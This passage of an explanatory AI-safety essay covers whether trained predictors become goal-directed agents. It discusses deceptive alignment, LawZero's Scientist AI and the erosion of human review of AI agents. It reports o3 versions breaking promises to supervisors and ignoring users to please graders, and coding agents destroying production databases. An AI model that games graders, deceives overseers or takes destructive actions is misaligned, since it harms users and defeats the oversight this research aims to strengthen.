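A language model could also acquire goal-directed behaviour without developing its own search procedure. Developers first train it to predict text written by people, who write to get things done. To continue a hospital manager's memo accurately, the model needs some representation of what the manager is trying to achieve.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) is more optimistic than the 2019 paper about whether such a model remains a predictor. Its main reason is that prediction is a simple goal. Once a model knows a great deal about the world, "predict the next piece of text" takes very little extra to specify, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot. An inner optimiser with some other goal therefore has less of an advantage in simplicity. Training on prediction also rewards each guess separately, so nothing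 in it directly encourages the model to care about later results. And a model gains little at first from knowing that it is a model in training.

They also see serious arguments on the other side. People plan over years, so a model that predicts them well needs the machinery for long-term planning, and further training could put that machinery to direct use. The goal of prediction is also less simple than it looks, because the model has to specify how events in the world end up as text in its data. "Do whatever gains the most power" might turn out to be a shorter way of generating the same answers.

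A predictor can also do harm while remaining a predictor. Asked to continue a plan by a brilliant and ruthless strategist, it should write what the strategist would write, including any manipulation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* worries most about a model that predicts the output of a dangerous AI because it judges that such an AI probably wrote the text. Imperfect prediction brings its own trouble. Suppose the planner predicts managers' plans by inferring their aim and then planning towards it. If it plans well but infers the aim badly, it may write a very competent plan for emptying the list when the managers wanted to treat patients. (LawZero has tried to put a bound on how likely a trained predictor is to be dangerous, which *Training a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its answers* examines.)

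Reinforcement learning makes this harder to judge. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that it might only narrow a predictor's predictions, so that the model continues every text as a helpful expert would, or it might produce an agent that works for high reward. An agent could result if training keeps the expert's ability to pursue goals and discards everything else about the expert, since the model no longer has to predict anybody else. It could also result if describing the right sort of expert takes more space than describing a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward. The first route seems less likely if developers mix ordinary prediction back into the training or penalise the model for drifting from its original predictions. The paper considers the harmless outcome, in which training only narrows the predictions, plausible but uncertain.

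Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add. According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), some find that it mostly makes a model favour answers it could already give, while others find genuine improvement. The paper proves that, in the worst case, going far beyond the original model can take exponentially many rewarded attempts. If this holds for planners, reinforcement learning would seldom produce a goal-directed style that was absent from the original predictions. But human text is full of scheming, so training could still make a rare style the usual one.

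### Before and after reinforcement learning

Two experiments from 2026 followed models through reinforcement learning, and they found different trends because they measured different things.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The model's reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Each version answered the same 76 questions, which invite reasoning about strategies such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether such reasoning appeared.

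| Point in training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation of worked examples | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

If reinforcement learning steadily built up a drive for power, the figure should have kept rising. The figure also fell in a preliminary test of a larger, 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end. The peak is less certain than the fall, because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), which could hide some reasoning if later versions write more of it. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a model can write about avoiding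 shutdown without having any such goal. For example, a model that is good at predicting science fiction would write about it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI came closer to Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, because they changed what a model believed about the effects of its answers. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant only to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the program grading the model's work rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the program rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit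 promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the models also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences in programming style over those of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training, so they had not simply become more suggestible. In a separate comparison, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

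The researchers used documents because a model may recognise that a preference stated in its instructions is a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised this and chose the user's preferred style for that reason. Some of the o3 versions wrote openly about graders. When a user asked for an odd number, one late version noticed a label suggesting that the grader rewarded even numbers, and disregarded the request.

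These results are good evidence that a model can represent a reaction to its output and choose the output to suit. In the hospital's case, the planner would write for whoever it believes is grading the plan. But a grader's verdict on one answer is a very narrow part of the world, and the tests did not show a model giving up reward on one task to gain something on a later one. The two studies are also compatible, because a model that writes what it thinks graders reward could well talk less about avoiding shutdown. A falling score on questions like OLMo's therefore cannot by itself rule out a goal.

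Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal. Hubinger and colleagues described the second kind in 2019 and called it *deceptive alignment*. In their example, trainers want a network to go to corner A of a grid, but its inner goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five runs, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. Going to A first works only if the goal covers later runs, the network knows what training is selecting for, and it expects the corrections to end.

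### Is a goal about the world the easy thing to learn?

The theoretical disagreement is about simplicity. One side argues that the most compact way to do well on thousands of different tasks may be a single process that takes in any situation and works towards a goal, as the maze solver does. On this view, almost any lasting goal would lead to high reward, because a network that understood that it was being trained would earn reward in order to protect its goal.

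On the other side, a reward for plan quality does not select for goals about the world. A planner can already get full reward by scoring imagined outcomes and outputting the plan that scores best. To become an agent, it would also need to represent its text as something that affects the world, predict how readers will respond, and care about the results. These additions would make the network more complicated without increasing its reward. The maze solver fits this view just as well, because its compactness comes from a general method for finding paths, which does not require wanting to reach any particular place.

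The o3 results don't settle which of these views is right. The reward in that training was a grader's verdict, so the training could have selected directly for attention to graders, much as outcome-based training selects for a plan's effect on staff. A test would need training in which the reward never depends on a plan's effect on readers. The hospital could train a series of planners on increasingly varied problems in simulated hospitals, where the simulator carries out the top-ranked plan however it is worded. It could then use Højmark and colleagues' method to convince one copy of each planner that real staff always adopt the first plan listed, and another copy that they always adopt the second.

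Only a planner with a goal about the real list would change its order to suit what it believed about the staff, as with the route finder whose drivers always took the second route. If planners started doing this, and did it more as their training problems became more varied, even though no reward had ever depended on it, that would strongly support the simplicity argument. If only planners that had also trained on real staff reactions did it, the counter-argument would look right.

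The hospital would have to run the same test on the language model before its planning training, because that model might switch the order just by imitating a helpful adviser. It would also need a test across requests, such as a case where a worse plan on Monday would give the planner more say on Tuesday. A planner that recognised the experiment could still hide a goal by leaving the order alone. To check for a hidden goal, researchers would have to find where the network represents its readers' reactions, change that representation, and see whether the plan changes too, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban routes.

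## Training a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its answers

Because hidden goals are hard to find in a finished model, some researchers prefer to train models in a way that makes such goals very unlikely. LawZero is trying to do this with the Scientist AI, a system that only makes predictions. LawZero is based in Montreal. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started it in June 2025, and philanthropists gave $40 million. For this system, "stable" means that its answers continue to depend only on the evidence, even when those answers change what people do.

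### From two parts to three stages

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system in which a world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Scientists could use the system for research, and companies could use it as a guardrail that checks an AI agent's proposed actions. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, the system could predict what would happen in an imagined world where it has no effect, much as a counterfactual oracle does.

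Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divided agency into the actions open to a system, its preferences about outcomes, and its intelligence. They want to keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. Their design has a generator, which can propose any idea or argument, and a neutral estimator, which estimates how likely each one is to be true. The generator is allowed to produce misleading arguments as long as the estimator assesses them fairly.

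Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account so far in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the estimator the Predictor and argue formally that it is safe. Their design has three stages: labelling the data, training the Predictor, and deciding which answers to release.

### Marking text as fact or as a claim

People write for their own purposes, so a language model that learns to continue persuasive memos also learns to write them. The first stage, *contextualisation*, rewrites each record as a true statement. If a supplier claims in a brochure that its booking system halves cancellations, the dataset records that the supplier printed this claim on a certain date. Bengio and colleagues call this a *communication act*. They reserve another form, *factual syntax*, for direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of programs that somebody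 has run.

The truth of the supplier's claim becomes a *latent variable*, something the data don't show directly but that may help explain them. The possible explanations used in training must always include that somebody made a claim because it is true. Suppose that before anyone sees the brochure, there is a 30% chance that the system halves cancellations. The supplier would print the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.90 if it were false, so the brochure raises the chance only to 31%. If the claim came instead from an auditor who would make it with probability 0.50 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false, the chance would rise to 81%.

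Users then put their questions in factual syntax, so the answer is the probability that the system halves cancellations rather than a prediction of what a supplier would say about it. This removes one way a model can acquire goals, which is by imitating people who have them.

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualisation but give no finished algorithm. Their examples also leave the boundary between factual syntax and communication acts unclear. They put "The Earth orbits the Sun" in factual syntax, but elsewhere treat published scientific theories as communication acts. Outside science and mathematics, most records would be communication acts, so the network would see few direct examples of factual syntax. Bengio and colleagues still expect it to generalise, because a single fact can explain many different people's claims.

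This may be the hardest part to get right. In a talk, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, said he could not completely rule out that the latent variables would drift away from their ordinary meanings. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

### Training towards the posterior

In the second stage, developers train the Predictor to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*,

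$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

which is the probability of statement *y* given the context *x* and the *n* labelled records in the dataset *D<sub>n</sub>*. The *prior* *P<sub>0</sub>* gives every possible causal model a probability before anyone looks at the data, with shorter models getting more. The training loss is zero only if the Predictor gives the same answer as the posterior to every question. The Predictor starts from random parameters, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people.

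No computer can calculate this posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough computing power, the Predictor will almost never be confident when the posterior is uncertain. It may still report uncertainty about something it could have worked out. Bengio thinks this is enough for safety, since people can refuse any action that the Predictor doesn't confidently rate as safe.

Even an exact posterior can be wrong about the world. If no record mentions a drug's side effect, an honest Predictor may underestimate the danger. The safety argument does not cover this kind of error.

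### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Training is *consequence-invariant* if the effects of a model's own answers on the world, whether real, predicted or desired, never influence the developers' choice of model. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the training loss, each parameter update and the choice among saved copies of the model.

| Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Rewarding an answer for what happened after people read it | Training the Predictor to forecast what people will do after reading an answer |
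| Choosing among saved models by their results after release | Choosing among them by how well they fit the fixed dataset |
| Feeding the results of released answers into the current training run | Adding those results as ordinary records to the dataset for a later run |
| Favouring answers that would make future events easier to predict | Penalising answers that differ from the posterior |

The rule is stricter than MONA, which still rewards a reviewer's approval. It also excludes the kind of selection that made short-sighted learners influence their surroundings in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. But customers could reintroduce that selection by choosing which contracts to renew.

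The formal definition uses symmetry. Take any relabelling *σ* of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every coin that nobody has tossed yet. Let *T(Q → R)* be the probability that one training step turns Predictor *Q* into Predictor *R*, and let *σQ* be *Q* with its questions relabelled in the same way. Training must then satisfy

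$$T(Q \to R) = T(\sigma Q \to \sigma R).$$

Training that rewarded a Predictor for bringing about heads would break this rule, because swapping the labels would change which Predictor it favoured.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. Any forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself accurate, so if the Predictor forecasts a 70% chance of a step to the right, the chance becomes 70%. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker to position 5 with perfectly accurate forecasts, by favouring "right" below 5 and "left" above it. But left and right are symmetrical here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that favours "right" at −3 must favour "left" equally at 3, and cannot steer to 5 from every position. It can still steer to 0, because favouring "right" below 0 and "left" above it satisfies the symmetry.

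This protection exists only where the world has suitable symmetries. A clinic's closure and its survival generally have different probabilities, so no relabelling simply swaps them. In such cases, protection comes mainly from the plain rule against rewarding effects. Developers could check that rule in the training code, but Bengio and colleagues say the formal version is hard to verify by watching how a model behaves.

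### Deciding what to release

In the third stage, ordinary program code called the *scaffold* determines what happens to each answer. Before releasing one, it uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of a specified harm with and without the release. If the release would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, the scaffold withholds the answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the figure.

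The scaffold therefore chooses outputs for their effects. The whole system is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, even if the Predictor isn't. LawZero accepts this because the scaffold's goals are written in code that people can inspect.

Answers that each pass the check could still be dangerous together. Suppose a harm has a 1% chance if the system releases nothing, and each of 100 answers raises its log-odds by 0.05. If the increases add together, the chance of harm rises to 60%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore separately assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the whole series of releases safe.

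The scaffold also handles self-fulfilling forecasts. It asks the Predictor what the probability would be if it released a forecast *q*, and looks for a value that satisfies

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q} = q)\big),$$

where the "do" term means that the scaffold releases *q*. For the clinic whose closure forecasts of 20% and 95% would both come true, both values satisfy the equation. The scaffold then follows a written rule, such as choosing the forecast with less predicted harm, which would presumably be 20%. If no value works, it can choose the one that comes closest.

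The scaffold's choice still affects whether the clinic survives, but people can read the reason for it. The method also depends on the accuracy of the Predictor's forecasts that the scaffold never releases. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues called ensuring this accuracy "an open problem".

### Why a dangerous Predictor might be rare

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio uses the game of Go to explain why he thinks this is unlikely. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 such moves to win, a player who moves at random wins with probability 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>. Similarly, a Predictor that caused a disaster despite the guardrail would have to underestimate the danger many times.

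Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot, with 100 critical moments in its conversations with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, only one in 10<sup>20,000</sup> makes all 10,000 errors. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. In practice, a single wrong rule, such as treating every message about sleep as harmless, could cause thousands of errors at once.

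Rarity among all possible networks is also weak evidence, because accurate networks are extremely rare too and training still finds them. The formal argument therefore compares Predictors within narrow bands of training loss. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing nothing. The theorem then says that

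$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

*R<sub>shell</sub>* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. *C<sub>bad</sub>* is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. The share is therefore at most *C<sub>bad</sub>R<sub>shell</sub>* in every band, so it is at most that overall. If *R<sub>shell</sub>* were one in a million and *C<sub>bad</sub>* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 1,000 at every step of training.

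The theorem is useful only if dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss and training does not concentrate on them. Bengio and colleagues argue for both conditions but do not prove them. Formally, they require only that *C<sub>bad</sub>* be finite, but a finite number can still be large enough to make the bound useless.

### The geometric example

An appendix to the paper estimates how rare dangerous Predictors are in an idealised case. Within a band, a Predictor's errors form an arrow of fixed length that points in a random direction in *d* dimensions. Only *m* of those dimensions matter for the harm. The Predictor is dangerous if they contain at least a share *v* of the arrow's squared length, compared with an average share of *m/d*. The appendix gives the bound

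$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\, D\!\left(v \,\|\, m/d\right)\right], \qquad D(a \,\|\, b) = a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

With 1,000 dimensions, 10 of them relevant to the harm, and a threshold of 0.1, the bound is about 4 in 10<sup>32</sup>. If training made dangerous Predictors e<sup>70</sup> times as common, it would rise to about 0.1.

However, the formula appears to have the two arguments of *D* in the wrong order. Under the same lemma, the share follows a particular beta distribution, so its probability of reaching 0.1 is about 6 in 10<sup>18</sup>, far above the supposed upper limit. The standard derivation gives *D(m/d ‖ v)* instead, and a bound of about 3 in 10<sup>16</sup>. An enrichment of e<sup>33</sup> is enough to raise that bound to 0.07.

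The corrected share is still tiny, but it depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Dimensions | Relevant to the harm | Share that makes a Predictor dangerous | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 3 in 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10% | less than 1 in 10<sup>216</sup> |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 2 in 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10% | 2 in 10,000 |

Adding dimensions helps greatly if a dangerous Predictor must always concentrate a tenth of its error on the harm. But a few bad answers may be enough to cause the harm, however many other questions the Predictor can answer. The required share then falls as the number of dimensions grows, and the benefit disappears, as in the third row. The last row covers the case where harmful errors are less unusual, which Bengio and colleagues warn could happen if those errors lie in directions where a network can vary widely without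 changing its loss.

### Would training concentrate on the dangerous ones?

Bengio and colleagues expect little enrichment because consequence-invariant training contains no signal favouring dangerous Predictors. Their argument about inner optimisers is similar. Harmful errors have to form a coordinated pattern, whether they come from a hidden search or from ordinary inaccuracy. Such a pattern should be rare within a band, and training does not reward it.

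This answer is least convincing for an inner optimiser, because a single compact mechanism could produce all the coordinated errors. If training favours compact mechanisms, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019, it could make Predictors with such a mechanism more common without rewarding the effects of their answers.

As a further defence, a component called the Explainer generates statements that might explain an answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. A hidden agent should then either appear in these explanations or make errors that raise the loss. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might have beliefs it cannot express in language, which the Explainer would miss.

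The assumption about rarity is also hard to check. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter described drawing a network's parameters at random until the network has a low loss, and doubted anyone would consider this safer than ordinary training. *R<sub>shell</sub>* has to cover the share of networks produced this way that would be dangerous. Nobody can measure that share by simple sampling, because random networks almost never predict well.

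Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, but they suggest some. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among models with similar losses. Finding many would refute the rarity assumption, though finding none would not prove it. Researchers could also test whether the gradients used in training help to identify the dangerous models. If they do, that would suggest that training can concentrate on those models. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues said that LawZero was building the system gradually and testing each component at increasing scales.

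The paper also has a simpler result that does not depend on the assumption about enrichment. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. But real training stops before that limit, and the result does not rule out a Predictor that is dangerous before reaching it.

### LawZero's rules for tools

A Predictor trained on last year's records may need this week's roster to answer a question about the hospital. Bengio and colleagues allow it to use tools under these conditions:

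- The tool must reduce the error in the answer to the current question.
- Its results may serve only as context for that answer, and new documents must first go through contextualisation.
- Tool use must not train the Predictor to steer the world through its requests.
- If a learned component chooses the requests, its measure of success should be a lower training loss, not some effect in the world.

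A component that learned to look up rosters because they improved the forecasts would meet these conditions, but one rewarded whenever the waiting list fell would not. Bengio and colleagues concede that training the Predictor itself on interaction and downstream feedback would bring back the pressure their design excludes. Much of the agent training described in *Why a planner gains from seeking information* works this way.

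The Scientist AI also has no drive to run experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them instead of looking for a test. If managers asked why operations start late, it would report a 60% chance of a staff shortage and a 40% chance of bad scheduling, without requesting a survey. The scaffold could still use the Predictor's probabilities to calculate what a survey would be worth, and managers could decide whether to run one. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that scientists could use such predictions to design experiments without using reinforcement learning agents.

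### Is the line too sharp?

The 2025 proposal contrasts a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which only fits observations. A critic in the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* replied that a classifier trained to label chess moves by quality would become a chess player as soon as people used its labels to choose moves. The critic also expected most of the proposed safeguards to fail at superhuman levels of ability.

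Another commenter defended the distinction as a matter of degree. A system that takes many actions per second for years and is trained on a company's share price is at one extreme. Reinforcement learning for language models is less extreme, and training that scores only the output itself, whatever its effects, is at the other end. The commenter thought an agent could emerge by accident anywhere on this spectrum, but that this was much less likely when training scores only the output. The critic agreed that the proposals push away from agency.

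A further comment in the discussion was that if safer training needs more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra computing power might itself make agency more likely. The commenter thought that experiments might be needed to work out the net effect. This is a reasonable concern about the Scientist AI because the safety theorem doesn't cover how much computing power a useful Predictor would need.

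*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system cannot learn what causes what unless it acts or makes causal assumptions. This is too pessimistic if the data include other people's experiments. A trial that randomly assigned some wards to operate on Saturdays gives the same causal information no matter who ran it. The objection is stronger for questions that no past experiment has settled, because somebody would have to run a new one.

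The same critic points out that the answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to cure it. Consequence-invariant training does not prevent this, because that answer could be honest. The guardrail would have to detect the danger and withhold the answer.

### From a predictor to a planner

A plan such as "operate on Saturdays" is not true or false in the way a forecast is. The Predictor can estimate the chance that operating on Saturdays will bring the waiting list below 3,500, but somebody has to supply that goal. The hospital also needs a source of candidate plans and a rule for choosing among them. In LawZero's design, the generator could propose plans, the Predictor could estimate each one's chances of success and harm, and the scaffold could rank them. This is essentially Karnofsky's loop, with the Predictor as the function that Tallinn worried about.

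If LawZero's assumptions hold, these estimates will not favour a plan merely because doing so would lead managers to choose it. Consequence-invariant training does not reward the predictor for steering managers to a more predictable plan, which was the problem in Othman and Sandholm's example.

The ranking would also be easier to inspect than a trained planner's. Managers could read the scaffold's code to check that it scores each plan by what would happen if staff carried it out, not by the effect of displaying the plan.

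The safety bound does not carry over as well, because the scaffold searches through many plans and ranks them by the Predictor's estimates. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a 50% chance of success, and the Predictor's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. On average, the top-ranked plan will have an estimated chance of about 66%. The exact posterior would not mislead managers in this way if its prior were sound, but any real Predictor only approximates it.

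The same thing can happen with estimates of harm. The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare applies to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. With 100,000 plans to choose from, one ordinary underestimate could put a harmful plan at the top of the list. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes and the safety of agentic scaffolds from their argument.

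If the hospital rewards the generator for plans that the Predictor rates highly, the generator may learn whatever wording produces high ratings, much as the writer in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment learned to use tone. Contextualisation might help, because the Predictor would treat a plan's promises as claims somebody has made. But Bengio acknowledged in his talk that developers will have to design agents not to exploit weaknesses in the guardrail.

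The hospital could avoid this pressure by training the generator only to imitate past plans, though it might then get fewer new ideas. It could also have someone check the top-ranked plans without relying on the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends a similar combination, in which the Scientist AI predicts risks and other parts of the system provide independent verification.

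## How planners are connected to action in practice

A hospital that uses an AI planner has to pay someone to check its plans, and can stop checking them whenever it likes. If managers let the software book operating theatres itself, the planner can then act even though its network hasn't changed. "Stable" here means that people keep the restriction in place, and that a model that could act doesn't do so when asked only to plan.

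### What it costs to keep a reviewer

Gwern's economic argument against tool AI starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If human review takes a share *h* of the time for each decision, and everything else becomes *k* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}.$$

The speedup never exceeds 1/*h*, however large *k* becomes. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a share-trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, so a better program can at most double the speed.

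Removing the reviewer has no such limit. Suppose a decision takes five hours of computing and five hours of review, and the planner then improves.

| Planner's time | Review time | Total | Speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours | 2 times |
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 6 hours | 6 times |
| 6 minutes | 5 hours | 5 hours 6 minutes | 51 times |

A firm that was satisfied with its reviewers last year may therefore want to stop using them this year, even though they work as fast as ever.

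How much the delay from review matters depends on the work. The hospital's plans take six months to carry out, so if managers spend two days reviewing one, dropping the review saves about 1% of the time. A program that reassigned operating theatre slots every few minutes would spend most of the day waiting for approval.

Reviewers can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers, and grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. According to Gwern, by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

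### Approving without reading

Gwern also expects people to check less as they come to trust a system. Some figures on this are now available from Claude Code, a programming tool in which a language model edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the tool asks for approval before each such step. Users who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention.

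According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But carelessness would be easy to miss, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves everything unread makes the right choice 99.9% of the time.

In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these approval decisions. Anthropic made it the default on several subscription plans and reported that it did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. Among business customers who adopted it, auto mode users completed about 25% more proposed code changes. By Amdahl's law, eliminating approvals would produce that gain if they had taken a fifth of the time, but the people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive.

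In 2012, Karnofsky proposed something similar for data collection, in the part of an essay that a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Auto mode applies the idea to changing files and running programs.

The website jc-aiwiki, summarising an Anthropic study of Claude Code, reports that the use of automatic approval rises from 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupt the model also rises, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong.

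A person may not have time to step in before an agent does damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two losses from ordinary use. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor erased the production database of a company called PocketOS and the backup stored alongside it. Jer Crane, who reported the PocketOS loss, said it took nine seconds.

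### What pushes the other way

Losses like these give owners a reason to keep the reviewer, but only if the owners bear them. Suppose reviewing a decision costs the hospital £200 in managers' time and catches a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 decisions. If the mistake would cost the hospital £100,000, each review saves it £100 on average and looks like a waste of money. If the law makes the hospital pay for the full harm to patients, say £500,000, each review saves it £500 and is worth keeping.

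Gwern thinks several things could slow or stop the adoption of agents, including regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss the same conflict for AI progress in general. They think a large, visible accident could change public opinion, liability rules and regulators' conditions, but that economic and military competition might override these changes.

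Regulation can help by requiring every hospital to keep its reviewers, so that none gains an advantage by dropping them. Without such a rule, a hospital that keeps its reviewers pays for them alone while its competitors get faster.

### From answering questions to taking actions

ChatGPT could only write text when OpenAI released it in November 2022. People asked it for plans and then carried them out or ignored them, much as Karnofsky had imagined. A few research systems already acted on a model's plans. In Google's PaLM-SayCan, also from 2022, a language model chose the steps a robot carried out.

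In the spring of 2023, hobbyists began putting GPT-4 inside simple loops, with no retraining. The best known, Auto-GPT, prompted the model for a next step, carried out that step, and added the result to the next prompt.

Developers soon built the same parts into their own products. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) reviews this shift, from language models connected to outside software to groups of agents that share a memory and divide the work. All of this belongs to the scaffold. A tool turns some of the model's text into commands, memory brings earlier results into later requests, and a loop keeps calling the model until the job is finished. An owner can delete any of these parts, leaving a model that only writes text.

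Training is harder to undo than access to tools, because it changes a model's parameters, and deleting the tools doesn't change them back. Developers now put models through a great deal of reinforcement learning, some of it over whole tasks, as *Why a planner gains from seeking information* described. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI suspects training on long tasks is why its Kimi K3 model is sometimes too proactive when a request is ambiguous. This remains a suspicion because nobody has published a comparison with a Kimi K3 that skipped the training.

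Some of the growth in autonomy came from users. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. According to jc-aiwiki, this growth was steady rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that people were handing more work to models that could already do it. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

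Coding agents spread quickly after that. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

### Was Karnofsky right?

In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that a tool-AGI was possible and that it "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". The record supports the first claim much better than the second.

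In its first months, ChatGPT was a very general system that only answered users. It showed that broad ability doesn't require any means of acting, which many of Karnofsky's critics had doubted. But a language model has no separate calculating step, so this kind of tool lacks the feature Karnofsky relied on to make it safe.

The default picture looked reasonable for a while as a forecast of what people would build. In April 2023, Ben West asked readers of two forums about this forecast in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction*. One respondent said both sides had been fairly wrong, since AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". Another thought development was clearly heading towards agents, but would admit to being very wrong if, in five more years, the best systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take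 long series of actions without people, provided nobody had coordinated to prevent it. A LessWrong respondent credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was winning.

By late 2026, well before the five years are up, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer agents that carry out long series of actions. Karnofsky remarked in 2011 that connecting such a program to the world would be neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person, but Auto-GPT showed that it was easy, and the figures from Claude Code show why it is tempting.

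In 2012, Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to gain power quickly. He thought a programmer who did so would be deliberately ignoring conventional wisdom about safety and should be stopped with security measures. Instead, companies released agents that asked permission, found that users approved nearly everything, and then made the agents ask less often. A commenter on the reposted objection came closer to predicting this, listing self-driving cars, autopilots and trading programs and concluding that "tools won't remain mere tools for long".

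Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he had revised his view of the tool approach. A longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his reasons. He had come to think that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that it made programs' inner workings very hard to understand. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, but a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

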